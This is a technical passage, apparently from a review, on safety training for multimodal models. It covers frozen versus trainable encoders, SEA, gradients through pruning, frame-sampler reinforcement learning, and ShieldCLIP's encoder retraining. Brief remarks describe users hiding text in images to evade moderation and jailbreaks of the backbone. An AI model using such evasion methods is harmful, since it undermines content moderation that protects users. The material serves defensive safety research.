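Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, bypass the encoder altogether. Their aim is to avoid the expense of collecting harmful images, videos and recordings. The method has three steps:

1. Run a blank image through the encoder and keep the resulting vectors.
2. With the whole model frozen, adjust those vectors until the model describes them as showing a chosen harmful activity.
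3. Pair the vectors with a request that mentions only "this activity", and train the model to answer safely.

The second step takes up to 24 seconds on a single graphics card. The vectors it finds may not match those produced by any real picture. If the encoder drops a harmful detail from real images, SEA would train the backbone to respond to a signal it never receives in use.

| Recipe | Encoder | Connector | Backbone |
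|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* | Frozen | Frozen | Trained with LoRA |
| Ding and colleagues, text only | Frozen | Frozen | Trained |
| Ding and colleagues, images and text | Frozen | Trained | Trained |
| Lu and colleagues | Bypassed | Depends on the training method | Trained |
| Xia and colleagues | Unclear | Probably trained | Trained |

ParaBridge and the training on children's voices also left the audio encoder frozen. According to Lu and colleagues, most multimodal models freeze the encoder during instruction fine-tuning, the stage where safety examples are easiest to add.

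Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's encoders as frozen and mentions safety measures during training, but doesn't specify which weights those measures changed. The 12B Gemma 4 model uses a single projection with 35 million weights in place of an encoder with 550 million, so safety training that updated both the projection and the backbone would reach everything after preprocessing.

### What training can achieve with a frozen encoder

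Safety training can still do a lot when the encoder is frozen. Ding and colleagues used MSSBench, which pairs the same request with two pictures, one that makes it safe and one that makes it dangerous. A model should help in the first case and warn in the second. If it ignored the pictures, its accuracies on the two cases would add up to about 100%.

| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | Accuracy, safe picture | Accuracy, dangerous picture | Total |
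|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.0% | 102.7% |
| Text only | 99.3% | 1.0% | 100.3% |
| Images with short refusals | 63.3% | 60.3% | 123.7% |
| Images with reasoned answers | 88.3% | 35.4% | 123.8% |

Both kinds of training on images taught the model to use the pictures to about the same degree. Training on reasoned answers mainly made it less likely to refuse. After training on short refusals, the model refused nearly half the safe requests even when the picture was plain white. In the three other models, the better of the two kinds of training raised the total by 7 to 22 points.

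InternVL's encoder stayed frozen, so its output must already have contained some information that distinguishes safe scenes from dangerous ones. The experiment doesn't show whether training the connector was necessary, because the text-only version used different examples and updated fewer weights. Either difference could explain why it did worse.

### How far the gradient reaches

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. Software calculates gradients backwards from the answer. Let L be the error, T the tokens, E the encoder's output and ω the encoder's weights. Then

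∂L/∂ω = ∂L/∂T · ∂T/∂E · ∂E/∂ω

The three factors describe how the error depends on the tokens, how the tokens depend on the encoder's output, and how that output depends on the encoder's weights. Freezing the backbone stops training from updating its weights, but the gradient still passes through it. A developer can therefore train an encoder inside a model whose other weights are all fixed. SEA's second step also relies on this when it sends the gradient back through a frozen backbone and connector to the vectors it adjusts.

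Preprocessing resizes the photograph before it reaches the encoder. Each resized pixel is a weighted average of original pixels, so software can calculate the gradient of the error with respect to the original photograph. But resizing has no parameters for training to update, because a fixed rule sets the new size.

A frame schedule provides even less training signal. Moving a sampling time from 8 seconds to 8.01 seconds usually selects the same frame, so the error doesn't change and the gradient is zero. A skipped frame has no effect on the answer, so the error carries no information about whether keeping it would have helped.

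Pruning blocks part of the gradient. Suppose the system keeps the 64 highest-scoring tokens, the lowest of which scores 0.0101, and deletes a warning label that scores 0.0100. Raising the label's score to 0.01005 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.0102 brings the label back. The gradient is zero on both sides of that jump, so it doesn't push the deleted label's score up. Training can still improve the contents of the tokens that are kept, and it may change the scores as a side effect if they come from weights it updates.

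### Two ways to train a choice

One way around the jump is to make the choice gradual during training. The system keeps every token and multiplies its influence by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − c)/τ))

Here s is the token's score, c is the cutoff and τ controls how sharp the gate is. With τ = 1, a token whose score is 0.5 below the cutoff has a gate value of 0.38. Raising its score by 0.1 increases the gate value to 0.40. If the token shows a hazard the model should mention, this reduces the error slightly, so training raises the scores of such tokens.

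This approach is called a differentiable relaxation. It saves no computation during training, since the backbone has to process every token. It also creates a mismatch, because a deployed system that prunes will delete a token that kept 38% of its influence during training. Lowering τ gradually reduces the mismatch but weakens the training signal. At τ = 0.1, the same token's gate is 0.007.

Reinforcement learning can instead treat the choice as an action. A network gives each possible selection a an internal probability π(a), the system tries one, and the model's answer earns a reward R. If b is the average reward, training follows the average of

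(R − b) · ∇ log π(a)

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning makes selections more likely if they led to a higher reward than average, and it doesn't need a gradient through the selection step. The hazard-finding model that learned to zoom was trained this way, and its action was to choose a rectangle to zoom in on. The same method could train a system to choose frames or tokens.

Learning is slow when successes are rare. Suppose a frame sampler includes an assault in 5% of its attempts, and the model earns a reward only when it warns about an assault in the frames it received. With six attempts per video, all six miss the assault about 74% of the time and get equal rewards, so the sampler learns nothing from that video. The sampler also needs some clue to where the assault is, such as a soundtrack or a low-resolution preview.

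When training a frame sampler, the reward matters as much as the method. A sampler rewarded only for helping to answer the user's question would learn to skip frames that don't help, so safety training would have to reward it for finding harm the user didn't ask about.

### Does training the encoder help?

Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 turns text, images, video and sound into single vectors for tasks such as search. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, trained two versions from the same starting point, one with a frozen image encoder and one with a trainable one:

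| Image encoder | Images | Video | Documents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 44.4 | 39.2 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| Trainable | 50.1 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 52.3 |

Documents gained least from a better encoder, although they depend heavily on small details. Increasing the token budget helped them much more. In a separate test on one trained model, the document score rose from 51.6 with 70 tokens to 63.4 with 280 and 67.6 with 560. The two tests used different training recipes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better encoder is a poor substitute for enough tokens when the risk is in small print.

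These scores measure general ability in a model that produces vectors rather than answers. For models that write answers, Schechter Vera and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of frozen and trainable encoders as mixed, citing Cambrian-1, Prismatic VLMs and MM1. Safety training also uses far less data. EmbeddingGemma 2 processed about 2 trillion tokens in its first stage of multimodal training, while Ding and colleagues' own safety set has about 4,000 examples. A set that small could easily teach an encoder a few obvious signs of danger and damage its other abilities.

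The hidden-text experiment described earlier comes close to a controlled comparison on safety, because people hide text in real uploads to get past moderation. Training only the encoder greatly improved the model's reading of this text, while training only the backbone barely helped. This is strong evidence for unfreezing the encoder when it fails to bring out a detail, but the experiment measured reading, not whether the model refused or warned. In the voice experiments, training the backbone was enough. The benefit of training the encoder therefore probably depends mostly on what it already passes on when frozen.

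### Training an encoder to hide harm

Safety training can also change the encoder directly. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) retrained both encoders with LoRA so that harmful inputs produce the vectors of harmless ones.

The training data started with ordinary captioned photographs. A language model rewrote each caption around a harmful idea, and an image generator drew the result, so most harmful pictures had a harmless counterpart showing a similar scene. However, 47.7% of the generated pairs had a harmless picture, a harmless caption or both. An earlier version of the method treated every generated item as harmful, but ShieldCLIP labels pictures and captions separately and keeps the vectors of harmless ones close to their original values.

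For a harmful picture x_h and its harmless counterpart x_s, training tries to raise two similarities:

cos(V(x_h), V₀(x_s)) and cos(V(x_s), V₀(x_s))

V is the encoder being trained, and V₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If both similarities reached 1, the harmful and harmless pictures would have vectors pointing in the same direction. CLIP compares only direction, so the developer would have deliberately created a collision. Real training stops well short of this limit, and other parts of the training objective keep matching pictures and captions together.

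When Poppi and colleagues put the new encoder into a version of LLaVA, the share of harmful captions fell from 58.6% to 12.5% on 1,000 images from a nudity dataset. On images with a wider range of harmful content, it fell from 8.8% to 2.5%.

In one example, the model with the original encoder described a sink full of what appeared to be blood and suggested that someone was injured. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink full of water with a spoon floating in it. The new caption is inoffensive, but it would be useless to someone asking whether the scene was an emergency.

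The search results show the same pattern. Poppi and colleagues searched a collection of safe and harmful captions for the closest match to each of a set of harmful images. The closest caption was harmful 95.4% of the time with the original CLIP and 20.8% of the time with ShieldCLIP. They count this as an improvement, and it is one for a search engine that should not return harmful text. But a moderation system that used ShieldCLIP's closest match to detect harm would miss about four in five harmful images.

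The harmful detail may still be recoverable. The training objective compares one summary vector per image, but LLaVA's backbone receives vectors for individual patches, and these might still distinguish blood from water. Training a probe on the patch vectors would test this, as would fine-tuning the backbone to report injuries while the new encoder stays frozen. The published checks on preserved ability cover ordinary objects, scenes and food, so they don't test for harmful detail. Even among these, accuracy on food photographs fell from 88.1% to 79.5%, though it hardly changed on several other sets.

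### Where to put the protection

One advantage of putting protection in the encoder is that several systems can use the same pair of retrained encoders. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, ShieldCLIP's text encoder cut the share of harmful pictures from 38.1% to 3.5% on a standard set of risky prompts. The protection also doesn't depend on the backbone refusing, because no jailbreak can make the backbone describe a detail that the tokens no longer contain.

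In the usual design, the image encoder doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't keep an injury visible for a nurse and hide it from someone who wants gory descriptions. The backbone receives both the picture and the request, so it can learn to treat these cases differently. Labeling mistakes are also harder to undo in an encoder, because if training hides something harmless, the backbone may be unable to correct the error. People agreed with ShieldCLIP's automatic image labels 81% of the time.

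Hiding harmful content from the model is therefore reasonable for a generator or search tool that never needs to discuss it, but bad for an assistant that should warn people. In the laboratory photograph, the user suggests that the bottle of nitric acid contains only water. An encoder trained to replace hazards with harmless counterparts could make the acid look like water to the model.

For such an assistant, a developer could unfreeze the encoder, reward correct warnings about harmful images, and penalise false alarms on matching harmless ones. The gradient would then push the encoder's representations of harmful and harmless scenes apart instead of together. This requires more testing than training the backbone alone, because changing the encoder changes the tokens for every image, including images in tasks unrelated to safety. A company that needs both kinds of protection could use a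 retrained encoder for its generator and an unmodified one for moderation.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table below has three rows for lost information because the remedy depends on which step discarded it. A backbone that can request a closer crop or more frames can sometimes recover information lost at any of the three steps, but only if something prompts the request.

For reweighted cases, safety training should include the compression that users will encounter. Results from EmbeddingGemma 2 weakly suggest that this can help. When tested with 70 tokens per video frame, a version trained with 70 scored 46.6 on video and a version trained with 140 scored 45.8. Training with 70 slightly lowered scores on still images and documents, so training at a mixture of settings seems safer than training only at the lowest.

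| Case | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Lost before the encoder | An assault between two sampled frames | The frame schedule, image size or token budget |
| Lost in the encoder or connector | Blood that the encoder has made identical to water | The weights of the encoder or connector |
| Lost in pruning | A warning label whose tokens the system deletes | The scoring rule or the number of tokens kept |
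| Hard to extract | Text hidden in a picture's light and dark areas | Usually the encoder, or the backbone with many more examples |
| Unused | A child's voice | The backbone |
| Reweighted | A harmful instruction that gains influence when background tokens disappear | The attention weights, as in Safety-Aware Pruning, or the backbone, trained with compression on |
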